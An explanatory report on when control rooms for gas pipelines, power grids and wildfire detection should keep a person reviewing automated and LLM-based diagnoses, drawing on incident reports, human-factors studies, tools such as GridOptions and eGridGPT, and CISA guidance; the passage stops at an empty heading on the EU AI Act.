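# Human review of automated diagnoses in critical infrastructure: when to keep a person in the loop

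## Automated diagnosis in control rooms and the people who check it

Power grids, pipelines, water systems and telephone networks cover too much ground for staff to watch in person, so the companies that own them run them from control rooms. There, operators on shift monitor measurements from distant equipment on screens and change settings or send out crews. The computers, controllers and sensors that run the pumps, valves and breakers are called operational technology. The part that gathers readings and carries commands back is usually a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) reports that US electricity transmission alone has about 140 primary and backup control centers, which process data from hundreds of thousands of substations every few seconds.

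Control rooms receive more data than anyone can read, so software sorts it. For a long time the software mostly raised alarms, and people had to work out what they meant. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) describes the result at the French grid company RTE, where operators had dozens of screens, too much information and little indication of what to do about it. Newer software also states which fault is causing the signals (an automated diagnosis) and sometimes suggests a remedy. Someone then has to decide how far to trust the diagnosis.

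### From sensor to action

One example is a suspected leak on a gas main, the buried pipe that carries gas along a street. Service lines branch off it to the houses. A regulator station upstream lowers the pressure of the incoming gas. A sensor on the main sends pressure readings to the control room. On its page *DANA*, the Italian gas distributor Italgas also lists gas volume, odorant level and equipment alarms among the signals its remote-control system records.

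Suppose the pressure in a gas pipe drops one winter morning. Detecting means noticing that the reading is lower than it should be. Diagnosing means working out why. The cause could be a leak, heavy demand on a cold day, a faulty regulator, a failing sensor or a crew at work on the pipe. Recommending means proposing a response, such as sending a technician to a particular corner with a gas detector. Acting means carrying out a response, such as closing a valve and cutting off the street. Software can do any of these without doing the others. Human-factors researchers have a similar four-stage model of automation.

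Pipeline operators can often detect an anomaly without knowing whether it is a leak. Shaw, Phillips and colleagues (2012), in *Leak Detection Study*, written for the US pipeline regulator, explained that most leak-detection technologies infer a leak from a secondary effect, such as abnormal pressure or a mismatch between what enters the pipe and what leaves it. Those effects often have other causes. Operators therefore confirm a detection before shutting the pipeline down, and how long the whole response should take depends on how reliable the first detection is and how severe a release would be. Leaks are harder to infer in gas pipelines because gas compresses, so a leak far from the sensor produces a measurable pressure drop only if the loss is large.

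Shaw and colleagues examined US incident reports from January 2010 to July 2012 and found that the control room was the first to identify a release on gas distribution lines less than 1% of the time. Emergency responders were first in 157 of 276 cases. In practice, detection also relies on phone calls from people who smell gas. The figures are old, but *Improve Pipeline Leak Detection and Mitigation*, from the NTSB, the US agency that investigates pipeline accidents, still calls on the regulator to require tools that help gas control rooms recognize and locate leaks.

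Operators can detect a problem well before they can diagnose it. On September 13, 2018, excess gas pressure set off fires and explosions in the Merrimack Valley in Massachusetts. The NTSB traced them to a crew that had retired a cast-iron main. A regulator station's sensing lines, which signal the main's pressure to the regulators, were still connected to the retired pipe. As pressure fell there, the regulators opened fully and sent high-pressure gas toward homes. The control room in Columbus, Ohio, received alarms at 4:04 and 4:05 p.m., and the operator phoned a technician at 4:06. But the alarms showed only the pressure at two monitoring points, so technicians had to check 14 regulator stations to find the source. At 4:30, one of them heard gas rushing through the station on Winthrop Avenue and isolated it. Crews had closed all the valves by 7:24. One person died and 22 went to the hospital.

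The Columbus operator could not have closed a valve from the desk, because the SCADA system there could only monitor pressure. PHMSA, the US pipeline regulator, still counts someone in that position as a "controller", the industry's word for an operator, in its guidance *Control Room Management Frequently Asked Questions* (2018). The person qualifies by being responsible for watching the system and getting others to correct problems.

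A control system can sometimes act safely without diagnosing the fault. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026) describes a test in which a reasoning model (a language model that works through intermediate steps before answering) handled disturbances in a simulated chemical plant. The model could adjust settings within limits or switch on ready-made protections, but it could not move valves directly, and separate software checked every proposal. The plant stayed within its hard limits in all 39 episodes, with no person involved. Fifteen of those episodes would have shut the plant down under basic control, and in each the model named the true cause at least once. A fixed table of rules kept the plant just as safe but named the cause in only 2 of the 15.

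Similarly, a rule that closes a valve on the gas main when pressure collapses can make the street safer without identifying the fault, though the repair crew still needs to know where to dig. Actions that look safe can also fail if the diagnosis is wrong. In one of Alhazmi's runs, the same model on a lower reasoning setting mistook a change in the raw materials for a sticking valve. Each of its actions passed the software check, but the plant still shut down.

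### Three kinds of system and how they go wrong

The oldest kind of automated diagnosis is the fixed rule, such as raising an alarm if pressure stays below a set value for five minutes. Anyone can read the rule and see why it fired. But the rule treats every reading as correct and ignores everything outside its conditions, as the Merrimack Valley pressure regulators did mechanically. False alarms also become more likely as sensors are added. *A Multivariate Statistical Framework for Detection, Classification and Pre-localization of Anomalies* (2025) considers water networks with many sensors, each with its own threshold. If each sensor has a probability *p* of a false alarm and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm among *s* sensors is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*s*. The test network in *Interpretable Event Diagnosis in Water Distribution Networks* (2025) has 29 pressure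 sensors. With a 1% false-alarm rate per sensor, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 25% each time the system checks.

A trained classifier learns categories from examples of past faults and assigns each new case to one of them. It can detect combinations of signals that no one would think to write as a rule. It goes wrong when conditions no longer resemble the examples, a problem known as drift. If a utility replaces a cast-iron main with a plastic one at a different pressure, a classifier trained on the old pipe may mistake the new pipe's normal behavior for a leak. Its training data may also include too few serious leaks for it to recognize the next one.

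Large language models (LLMs) can take in material that the other kinds cannot, such as alarm text, repair manuals and a technician's notes. In *DiagFlowBench*, Gil de Avalle, Maruster and colleagues (2026) gave ten models industrial troubleshooting flowcharts and then introduced remarks that the flowcharts did not cover. The models chose a real step that did not fit in 15.7% to 67.4% of those cases, depending on the model. They invented a step, which is the more familiar worry, in only 2.2% to 8.6%. On the gas main, a model might tell a technician to recalibrate the pressure sensor when the technician has just reported a hissing sound. That instruction is in the manual, so a reviewer who checks only whether the step exists will approve it. The ten included older and smaller models such as GPT-4o Mini, and stronger ones may well do better.

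Adding an LLM to a good classifier does not necessarily improve diagnosis either. Kim (2026), in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, tested seven recent models on 150 runs of a simulated chemical plant. Unaided, the models picked the right fault category 64.67% of the time, compared with 83.33% for a trained classifier. When they saw the classifier's answer as well as the plant data, they reached 77.43%, better than on their own but worse than the classifier alone. In 140 of the 295 cases where the classifier could have corrected the LLM, the final answer stayed wrong. The LLMs gave up a right answer for the classifier's wrong one in 15 of 99 possible cases. The prompt described the classifier's output as not being physical evidence, which may have encouraged the models to discount it, but the shortfall persisted after changes to both the prompt and the classifier.

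A single utility may run all of these. Italgas has about fifty AI models in operation, ten of them generative, according to Dominelli's article *Artificial intelligence* in the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, place predictive models mostly near the equipment and LLMs mostly in business networks. In guidance written with agencies from five other countries, they say that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. Alhazmi's results are evidence against such a broad rule, at least where the model's authority is narrow and other software checks its actions, but they are not strong enough to overturn it. Even if 13 scenarios run three times each are treated as 39 independent trials, 39 successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 7%.

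### Errors by the system and errors by the reviewer

The reviewer is the person, often the operator, who checks an automated diagnosis before or after anyone acts on it. Mistakes can start with the software or the reviewer, and the usual terms distinguish between the two.

| Term | Meaning | Example on the gas main |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | The system reports a fault that is not there. | A failing sensor sets off a leak alarm on a sound pipe. |
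| Miss | A real fault goes unreported. | A small leak far from the sensor barely changes the reading. |
| Base rate | How often a fault really occurs among the cases examined. | One pressure drop in 50 comes from a leak. |
| Automation bias | The tendency to give a machine's output more weight than the other evidence justifies. | The operator believes the leak diagnosis over a crew whose instruments find no gas. |
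| Complacency | Checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. | After a good few months, the operator stops opening the pressure chart. |
| Commission error | Acting on a wrong automated diagnosis. | The operator cuts off a street over what was only heavy demand. |
| Omission error | Failing to act because the system raised no alarm. | A resident reports a smell of gas, and the operator sends nobody because the screen is clear. |

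The base rate of real faults is easy to overlook. Suppose the software detects 90% of leaks but also labels 10% of harmless pressure drops as leaks. If one in every 50 pressure drops is caused by a leak, 1,000 drops include 20 leaks, and the software finds 18 of them. It also reports a leak in 98 of the 980 harmless cases, so only 18 of its 116 leak diagnoses, about 16%, are right. An operator is therefore right to doubt most of them, but may still ignore one of the 18 real leaks. This is why CISA and ASD's ACSC tell utilities to compare a system's false positives with the base rate of true positives.

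### Three positions for a person

A human is in the loop in the strict sense when the software needs a person's approval to act. If it proposes closing a valve on a gas main, the valve stays open until the operator agrees. The software can also offer more than a single answer to accept or reject. GridOptions, for example, sets out evidence for and against several options. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) calls it the first AI-based decision-support tool deployed in a transmission control room. Approval takes time, and in the valve example it protects the main only if the operator responds before the gas ignites.

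Alternatively, the software acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. For example, it closes a valve, and the operator can reopen it or halt the sequence. This is faster, but it depends on the operator noticing an error early enough. CISA and ASD's ACSC urge caution because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They suggest building in points where a person rejoins the decision, triggered by a crossed safety threshold or a reading from a different sensor.

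An auditor reviews diagnoses only afterwards. For example, an engineer might compare last month's leak diagnoses with what the crews found when they dug. This is too late to help with those leaks, but the utility can use the results to correct the software before the next one, provided it has logged what the system received and what it did. Nobody filled any of these roles at Alhazmi's plant while it ran, but the saved transcripts would allow an audit.

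Operators remain subject to regulation when software is given more authority. PHMSA applies its control-room rules to them even where the SCADA system makes a pipeline safe automatically.

### When a reviewer is worth having

It is tempting to treat a human check as a free extra layer of safety. It isn't free. Reviewers take time, and they sometimes reject diagnoses that were right. A reviewer helps only by preventing more harm than the review causes or costs. For each diagnosis, the average net benefit is roughly

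*w* × *c* × *H* − (1 − *w*) × *r* × *K* − *D*

where *w* is the share of diagnoses that are wrong, *c* is the catch rate (the share of wrong diagnoses that the reviewer corrects) and *H* is the harm each correction prevents. On the other side, *r* is the share of right diagnoses that the reviewer rejects, *K* is the harm from each such wrongful override, and *D* is the cost of delay and staff time.

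Suppose 50 of 1,000 leak diagnoses are wrong. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors corrects 30 of them. If the same reviewer also rejects 4% of the 950 correct diagnoses, there are 38 wrongful overrides. Before counting *D*, review is worthwhile only if a correction prevents about 1.3 times as much harm as a wrongful override causes. That ratio may be easy to reach when an override only means a second site visit, but hard when it leaves gas escaping. If the software improves until only 10 in 1,000 diagnoses are wrong and the reviewer's performance stays the same, the required ratio rises to 6.6. Better software can therefore make the same reviewer do more harm than good, which is the most serious argument for removing the person.

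Research on human judgment gives that argument some support. Kim cites a 2024 finding by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone that combinations of people and AI do worse, on average, than the better of the two alone, especially when making decisions. Because this is an average, some reviewers may still help. In Kim's experiment, always choosing the correct answer when either the LLM or the classifier had it would have raised accuracy to 92.76%, more than nine percentage points above the classifier alone. A human reviewer could achieve a similar gain only by knowing when to overrule the software, which usually requires information the software lacks, such as what a technician can hear at the regulator station.

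## Deciding which steps the system may take alone

A utility can let software do one part of a job alone and keep a person in charge of the next. The usual model divides the job into four stages: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) offered this model in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* as a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far.

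On the gas main, collecting pressure readings is the first stage, diagnosing a leak is the second, deciding to close a valve is the third, and closing it is the fourth.

Each stage has its own level of automation, from a person doing everything to software doing everything. At the stage of choosing a response, software might list several options, recommend one, carry one out unless the operator vetoes it, or carry one out without asking.

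The levels can differ sharply from one stage to the next. A gas company could let software diagnose every pressure drop without human review but have operators decide whether to send a crew. The reverse is also possible, as with the rule that closes a valve automatically when pressure collapses, while people diagnose the cause.

An operator who sees only the words "leak at Elm Street" has formal authority over the response but little basis for choosing anything other than what the diagnosis implies. To have real control over the response, the operator also needs to see the readings behind the diagnosis and have time to look at them.

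It also makes little sense to give a whole control room a single level of automation. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, several airlines gave their pilots a rigid hierarchy of levels but dropped it after some experience, because pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in many combinations. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, had a similar difficulty when they tried to calculate how automated each of the six scenarios in a 1998 nuclear simulator study was. They used records of what the controllers, protections and automatic programs had done, and almost any classification was possible, depending on the formula. A utility can avoid the problem by granting authority for one function at a time, such as closing a particular valve.

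### Five tests for each step

Parasuraman and colleagues judged a division of work between people and machines mainly by its effect on the people: their workload, their grasp of the situation, and whether they become complacent or lose skills. Reliability and the consequences of a wrong action were secondary criteria. A utility deciding whether a system may take a step alone on a gas main should examine the step itself just as carefully: the time available, whether anyone can undo the action, the worst outcome, how familiar the fault is, and whether a person has evidence that the system lacks.

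A person can approve an action only if they have time to notice the problem, understand it and respond before harm occurs. Understanding often takes longest, as it did in the Merrimack Valley, where the operator phoned a technician long before anyone found the source of the problem. A utility that measures only how fast operators acknowledge alarms will overestimate how much they can review.

Protective relays on the power grid have to act without waiting for human approval. A relay measures the current and voltage on a line and, when they indicate a short circuit, signals a breaker to cut the line off, all within a fraction of a second. Otherwise, the fault could wreck equipment and destabilize the grid before an operator had read the alarm. Engineers instead choose and test the settings in advance, and study the records afterwards to see whether the relay should have tripped. Decisions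 too fast for a person to approve may become more common. RAND, a US research organization, describes AI as helping to create a grid that operates by the second, much faster than operators can respond.

A relay can act without human approval because it has a narrow job and follows a rule that engineers can test beforehand. An LLM that proposes rerouting power across a region is making a more complicated diagnosis, and it should not be allowed to act alone just because a human operator is slower.

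**Reversibility.** Reversing a command may not reverse its effects. If the system closes a gas valve, an operator can reopen it in moments, but pilot flames may have gone out in every house it supplied, and gas would then escape unburned. Crews have to visit the houses before the supply comes back. Sending a technician is much easier to undo, since the operator can call the van back.

The utility should compare the worst result of acting wrongly with the worst result of waiting. A needless visit wastes an hour or two, while a missed leak can destroy a house. In the earlier example, only 18 of 116 leak diagnoses were right. If the system automatically sent a technician each time, technicians would find one leak for every six or seven visits, which many gas companies would accept. The same accuracy would be far too low for shutting off the gas to entire streets.

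Software can most safely handle faults alone when they are common in its records and occur under the same conditions as before. The utility can check this by counting past cases, and should restart the count after a change to the network, such as a new main. A high confidence score is not a substitute for this check, because a classifier can be confident about a case that resembles nothing in its training data.

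An operator may know something the software doesn't, such as that a crew is working on the pipe. If the reviewer has only the readings the software has already used, approval may add little except delay. Sometimes it is better to give the software the missing evidence. If the software has the crew schedule, for example, the utility has one less reason to keep a person checking.

The tests can conflict. Gas escaping near houses leaves little time, which favors closing the valve automatically, but restoring supply afterward takes work, which favors asking a person first. Splitting the action often helps. The software could send a technician at once and leave the valve to the operator, with a rule set in advance for what happens if nobody answers.

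### What operators lose when software does more

Automating one step can also change how well people do the others. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the best-known evidence for this, a 2014 meta-analysis led by Onnasch that covered 18 experiments. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. A higher degree meant that software took over later stages or did more within a stage.

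The researchers ranked the versions in each experiment by degree of automation and again by how people performed with them. They used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the two rankings agreed. Tau is 1 if more automation always goes with a higher performance rank, −1 if it always goes with a lower one, and 0 if there is no overall trend.

When the automation worked, people generally performed better with more of it (average tau of 0.51 across 16 experiments). When it failed completely and people had to do the task by hand, those who had been using more automation generally did worse (−0.34 across nine experiments). As automation increased, people reported less workload (−0.24) but were also less aware of what was going on, which is called situation awareness (−0.29). Human-factors researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

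The losses were worst when software went from analyzing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that made this change, tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The researchers attribute this to people staying aware of the system's state when they choose actions themselves. On the gas main, this would mean that operators lose relatively little when software diagnoses leaks, but become much less able to take over once it also chooses the response.

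The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks. Judging by the published correlations, only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from members of the meta-analysis team. The method also uses ranks, which show the direction of an effect but not its size, so these figures don't show whether people took a few seconds longer or failed altogether.

A reviewer has to notice when working software has made a wrong diagnosis, which is also different from taking over from software that has stopped. The reviewer's job is probably harder in one respect, since a stopped system is difficult to miss. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer experiment that comes closer to that job. People managed simulated air traffic while software helped to detect aircraft on conflicting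 courses. When the software missed a conflict, people who had been using less automation resolved it faster.

### Whether professionals lose as much

Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. The four show no consistent pattern. Air traffic controllers did about equally well with different degrees of automation, both when the automation worked and when it failed. Airline pilots did better with more automation in routine conditions, but their experiment provided no figure for performance after a breakdown.

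In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) studied licensed crews carrying out realistic procedures in a full-plant nuclear control-room simulator, either by hand or with one of three degrees of software support. More automation did not make the crews measurably worse at handling a failure, and it did not reduce their workload. Their situation awareness increased, whereas the lumberjack effect predicts a decrease.

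Two other simulator studies that Jamieson and Skraaning reanalyzed gave similar results. In one, from 2009, automation took a plant from a cold start to half power, with operators helping when something failed. The researchers searched the results for moments when operators had lost track of the plant and found 17 probable cases. After experts examined those cases, they concluded that the expected loss of performance was absent. In the other, from 2002, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no detectable effect on how people handled failures. The participants were mostly engineers working alone, so the study is weak evidence about licensed crews.

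Wickens and colleagues replied that the licensed crews had never faced a failure of the automation itself. A valve in the plant failed to close, but the software guiding the crew kept working, and working software might well help people deal with a broken valve. Wickens and colleagues also argued that eight crews might be too few to reveal a difference. The study did not measure routine performance, and its test of situation awareness covered which readings were important but not whether operators knew their current values. The operators' own ratings suggested that they found it harder to stay in the loop as automation increased. Jamieson and Skraaning answered these criticisms in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and kept their conclusion.

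The kind of failure probably explains much of the difference. The nuclear result corresponds to a real leak on the gas main that the software handles correctly. It is good evidence that professional crews can use a highly automated aid and still deal with an equipment fault, but it provides very little evidence about how they would deal with a leak that the software attributes to cold weather.

Expertise may explain some of the rest. Licensed operators know the plant well enough to manage without the aid, and crew members can check one another, whereas a student with a few hours' training can do neither. The task may matter too, because working through a procedure step by step probably keeps people more alert than waiting for an occasional alarm. Each crew also used all four versions of the system, so after one stuck valve they may have been looking out for another. A utility with experienced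 crews can reasonably hope for smaller losses than those in the student experiments, but it shouldn't rely on its crews to catch wrong diagnoses until it has tested them with some.

LLMs make this harder to judge because a single model can summarize the readings, name the fault, recommend a response and, if connected to the controls, carry it out. *GenAI as Complete Cognitive Automation for Untrained Users at Population Scale* (2026) treats it as an open question whether the older findings hold when generative AI automates all four stages at once. A utility can still keep the stages apart, for example by showing the operator the diagnosis and the readings but holding back the recommendation until the operator has chosen a response.

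### When many operators use AI at once

The many companies on a grid make decisions that affect one another, so a division of work that suits one control room may cause trouble when others copy it. In the RAND working paper *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) explored this by simulating a grid as a game between generators, which produce power, and load aggregators, which supply it to consumers. Each player chose how much power to produce or take, and the game heavily penalized every player if the totals did not match.

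The players moved one at a time. The probability that a player chose action *a* was

exp(*T* × *u*(*a*)) / Σ exp(*T* × *u*(*b*))

where *u* is the player's payoff from an action, and the sum runs over every action *b* that the player could consider. A higher *T* makes the best action more likely, but poor ones always keep some chance. In the version that caused trouble, players with AI could consider every possible action, while players without it could consider only actions close to their current one. The researchers gave AI to one, three, six, ten or twelve players on each side, and also tried giving it to six players on one side only. They ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps for each arrangement.

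With only a few AI players, the grid as a whole improved and stayed close to its best result. With more of them, it improved faster at first, but more runs then fell into a much worse state and stayed there. Occasional bad choices caused this. Players without AI could make only small mistakes, which others could correct, but a player with AI could make a very large one. The next player to move might then be unable to compensate or might make another mistake.

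When the researchers restricted AI players to actions near their current one, the runs settled at a stable level that was better than the collapsed state but well below the best result. None of the other advantages they tested (faster decisions, more reliable communications and a greater tendency to pick the best action) caused the same collapse.

This result is not a forecast for real grids. In the simulation, "AI" means a longer list of possible actions, but a real system could have a long list and still make fewer bad choices. The model also leaves out overloaded lines and cascading failures. Tapia and colleagues could not fully reproduce the results of the earlier model they adapted, and they describe their findings as suggestive.

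The simulation doesn't test human review either. The players without AI followed the same formula as the AI players but had fewer options, so they didn't understand anything about the grid that the AI players missed. RAND's summary describes operators without AI struggling to make sense of the others' moves, but nothing in the model represents understanding a move. The working paper recommends human oversight or confining AI to less critical positions, but its results more directly support limiting how much a system can change in one step. A gas company could do this by capping how much software may adjust the pressure at each regulator station, especially if several stations can adjust at once.

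### Choosing how much authority to give

The options below run from least to most authority for the system, and a utility can choose a different one for each function. The utility needs a stronger reason to let the system go beyond diagnosis, because operators may then get less practice at choosing a response themselves.

| Authority | Example on the gas main | Conditions that suit it |
|---|---|---|
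| Shows data | The screen displays pressure readings, and the operator works out the cause. | The fault is unfamiliar, and the operator has time and other evidence. |
| Diagnoses | The system reports a probable leak and the readings behind it. The operator chooses the response. | Diagnoses are usually right, but the response is costly or hard to undo, or operators must be ready to take over. |
| Offers options | The system sets out the case for sending a technician, lowering the pressure or closing a valve. | Several responses are reasonable, and the best one depends on facts the system does not have. |
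| Recommends and waits | The system proposes closing the valve, which stays open until the operator agrees. | A wrong action could do serious harm, and there is time for a proper check. |
| Acts unless stopped | The system will send a technician in five minutes unless the operator cancels. | The fault is familiar, the action is easy to undo, and the operator may know of a reason to cancel. |
| Acts and reports | The system closes a valve as soon as pressure collapses, then tells the operator. | Harm would come before a person could respond, or a wrong action would do little damage. Engineers have tested the rule and limited what it can do. |

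## What control rooms do now and what the rules require

Two grid systems, GridOptions and eGridGPT, give advice and leave the decisions to an operator, but they give the operator very different things to check. GridOptions runs in the control room of TenneT, a Dutch grid company. eGridGPT comes from a US government laboratory and is at an earlier stage.

### GridOptions at TenneT

TenneT runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and large parts of Germany. It regularly faces congestion, when more power is due to flow through a line or transformer than it can safely carry. If an overloaded line disconnects, its power shifts to other lines, which can fail in turn and lead to a blackout. Operators can often prevent this by changing the connections inside a substation to reroute power.

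GridOptions searches for such changes up to 24 hours ahead. It looks for several distinct good solutions, whereas an ordinary optimizer returns a single best one (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025, *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*). One option might remove the whole overload with several switching actions, while another leaves a little of it but needs only one action. The operator compares the options, chooses one and has it carried out, for example by phoning instructions to a substation.

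The operator begins by choosing a day and a forecast. The tool then shows what would happen under the default plan, and the operator finds the congested hours and looks up which parts of the grid would be overloaded. The operator brings up the alternatives only after deciding that something has to be done, and checks them in the same way, down to a drawing of the exact switches. This order is sensible because an operator who has already studied the overload can compare the options against it. But the predicted overload and the predicted effects of the alternatives depend on the same forecast, so an error in the forecast could make both wrong.

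All eight of the tool's users at the time, all senior operators, took part in the study. Each worked through 11 small tasks in the control room and filled in a questionnaire about trust. Four finished without help, two asked a question about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often, but nobody failed a task. Average trust was moderate, at 69 out of 100. The operators had little experience with AI and were neutral about relying on it, but positive about its potential to support their work.

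Three of the eight then did broader tasks and rated the tool. They gave it 92 out of 100 for usability and rated their workload at zero. Two of the three were included because they had done especially well in the first session, and none was dealing with an emergency. Viebahn and colleagues, some of whom work at TenneT, point out that a more stressful situation might produce different results.

The study is good evidence that TenneT's operators can find their way around GridOptions, but the tool never offered a poor solution in the tests, so the study doesn't measure how often operators would catch one. This gap matters to a utility deciding how far to rely on its reviewers, because a tool that is easy to use could also be easy to agree with.

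*Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) reports that information in GridOptions flows only from the software to the operator. An operator who likes most of a plan but knows that one substation should stay as it is cannot tell the tool this and get a revised plan.

Their proposed remedy depends on how much time the operator has. They listened to operators think aloud in two control-room sessions and found that as an event gets closer, the forecast becomes more certain but time pressure increases. For a line that has just failed, the operator would restrict the search to one region and to actions that take under five minutes, and the software would quickly work out the options. For congestion later the same day, the operator would fix one substation's configuration, ask the software to work out a second substation's,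 and build up a plan in stages. For the next day, when weather forecasts may still disagree, the software would test a plan made for one forecast against another. It would also warn the operator if an adopted plan stopped working.

This would let operators contribute what they know before the software finalizes its options, which seems more useful than a veto at the end. It would also take more of their time, and an operator who helped shape a plan may find it harder to see its flaws. The paper presents a design and a prototype screen but no trial, so these effects are unknown.

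### eGridGPT and a simulated copy of the grid

eGridGPT is a project of the National Laboratory of the Rockies, formerly the National Renewable Energy Laboratory. It connects an LLM to the simulation tools that grid engineers already use. The operator types a question, and the model decides which tools to run and in what order. In an example from Choi and colleagues, the operator asks how the grid would behave just after a disturbance. The model writes a short program to fetch the files and run the simulation. If the result shows failures spreading from line to line, it writes another program to look for a remedy, such as changing how much each power plant produces.

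eGridGPT would check this advice with a digital twin, a simulated copy of the grid that combines a model of the network with live measurements. If the LLM proposes lowering the output of one power plant and raising another's, the twin applies the change to a copy of the grid's present state and calculates the new flows. If a line would exceed its limit, the proposal fails before it reaches the operator. The twin can also repeat the calculation with a line out of service, to test whether the remedy would still work after one more failure. Control rooms have had simulation software since the 1970s, but eGridGPT would run it automatically, many times over, on whatever the LLM suggests. The laboratory's simulator includes a model of the western North American grid with 8,387 substations and can replay years of past data.

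A digital twin is much better than an operator at detecting that a proposal would overload a line three substations away, but it is less help when the diagnosis is wrong. Choi and colleagues mention a familiar fault in grid data, in which the model shows a switch as open although measurements show power flowing through it. A twin with the wrong switch position would test the proposal against the wrong grid layout and might approve it. Similarly, a simulation can confirm that closing a valve on the gas main would isolate a leak, but not that there is a leak. It is therefore more useful for the operator to check the data than to repeat the calculation.

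The laboratory's first tool for control rooms, the SCADA Enhanced Alarm Intelligence Tool (SEA-IT), uses generative AI to interpret a flood of alarms and propose what to do next. Choi and colleagues estimate that operators could have received more than 100,000 alarms a day during the Texas winter storm of 2021, or more than one a second. The usual number is about 1,000 a day.

The slides in *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (Kroposki, 2025) show how the operator would stay in charge. The operator uses a tool called SEA-IT to check the alarms and run simulations. The tool displays three problems in turn, each with a proposed next step, and the operator answers yes or no to each proposal. It proposes restarting the data link when measurements have stopped arriving from many substations, then recalculating the flows when lines are overloaded. Last, it proposes adjusting the output of power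 plants when frequency is falling, a sign that the grid has too little generation.

Those three questions look alike on the screen, but wrongly approving the second only wastes a calculation, while a mistaken yes to the third changes what power plants are doing. The answers also depend on one another. With measurements missing, the overload might be an artifact of bad data, and an operator who quickly agrees to all three would never find out. It would be safer to let the tool rerun its calculations without asking, and to show a fuller screen, with the readings and their age, for the third question.

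In December 2025 Kroposki still listed the fully automated twin, working together with eGridGPT, as a next step. In the June presentation *Control Room of the Future*, Choi (2026) described SEA-IT as funded by the US Department of Energy and running on local computers, but named no utility that used it. Choi also listed obstacles: confidentiality agreements keep grid data from the people who would train the models, utilities have to recover the cost of new hardware through regulated prices, and an extreme event may not resemble anything in the training data.

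Others are at a similar point. In April 2026 slides, EPRI (2026), the US power industry's research institute, called its alarm tool, aLLarMa, "early stage". The tool gives novices longer explanations than experts, and it had only recently begun to suggest basic actions. California's grid operator went further in one respect by starting a pilot of a commercial generative AI platform in 2025, according to Smart Energy International's *California ISO pilots OATI's generative AI platform purpose-built for the energy industry* (2025). The pilot began with outage management, which involves more paperwork and is usually less urgent than emergency response.

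### Cameras that look for smoke

Wildfire detection is a simpler case in which people confirm machine detections every day. In 2023 the California fire agency Cal Fire and the University of California San Diego began running smoke-detection software on a network of more than 1,000 cameras, which the state's large electric utilities have helped fund. The software flags possible smoke, and staff check the image before sending anyone.

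Reuters reported that August that clouds, dust and truck exhaust could trigger false alerts, and that hundreds of specialists were checking the software's detections by hand. One alert came from the Cleveland National Forest at three in the morning. A captain sent about 60 firefighters, who put the fire out within 45 minutes. According to TIME magazine, the software correctly identified 77 fires before anyone called 911 in its first two months.

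The 77 fires are only the successes. Judging the reviewers would also require knowing how many false alerts they cleared and how many real fires they dismissed as dust. Still, the job suits a human reviewer unusually well. A trained person can assess the picture in seconds and turn the camera for a better look, and sending an engine to a dust cloud wastes little. A pressure drop on a gas main lacks the first two advantages, since the chart looks much the same whether the cause is a leak or a cold morning.

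### What the CISA guidance asks for

The guidance that CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partners published in December 2025 is advisory, so a utility can ignore it without penalty. It warns against using LLMs for safety decisions because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently, and because an LLM can produce false information that looks plausible. "Safety" here means physical safety, so the warning covers shutting off gas to a street but not drafting a maintenance schedule. It is less clear whether the warning covers SEA-IT, because the operator makes the decision about the power plants but an LLM chooses which decision to put forward.

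The agencies also tell utilities to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, citing safety and latency. Latency makes more sense as a reason to leave the fastest actions to conventional automation, such as the relays that cut off a faulty power line, than as a reason to add a person, who would make a slow system slower. The agencies say "limit" rather than "forbid", which leaves room for a narrow, well-tested rule that closes a valve automatically.

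Every process that uses AI should be able to revert to traditional automation or manual control, and the utility should decide in advance how poorly the AI must perform before that happens. Where software only makes recommendations, the agencies suggest putting them through the utility's existing approval process for changes. If a model suggests a new alarm threshold on the gas main, the engineer who signs off on other threshold changes would sign off on this one. The agencies also want staff to learn to check AI output against another source, such as a different sensor or what they can see and hear themselves.

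Utilities should know how often a system gives false positives and false negatives. A vendor can't compare these error rates with the base rate on its own, because the base rate depends on the utility's network. In the earlier example, where one pressure drop in 50 came from a leak, only 16% of leak diagnoses were right. On an old network where one drop in ten comes from a leak, half of the same software's leak diagnoses would be right. A utility that buys software based on another company's results may therefore get different results on its own network.

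The guidance says less about whether human review works. It says that oversight improves safety, reliability and trust, but it judges its worked example, a system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, by downtime, maintenance cost and equipment effectiveness. It says false alarms should be rare but sets no target for how many of the system's mistakes staff should catch.

### What the EU AI Act requires

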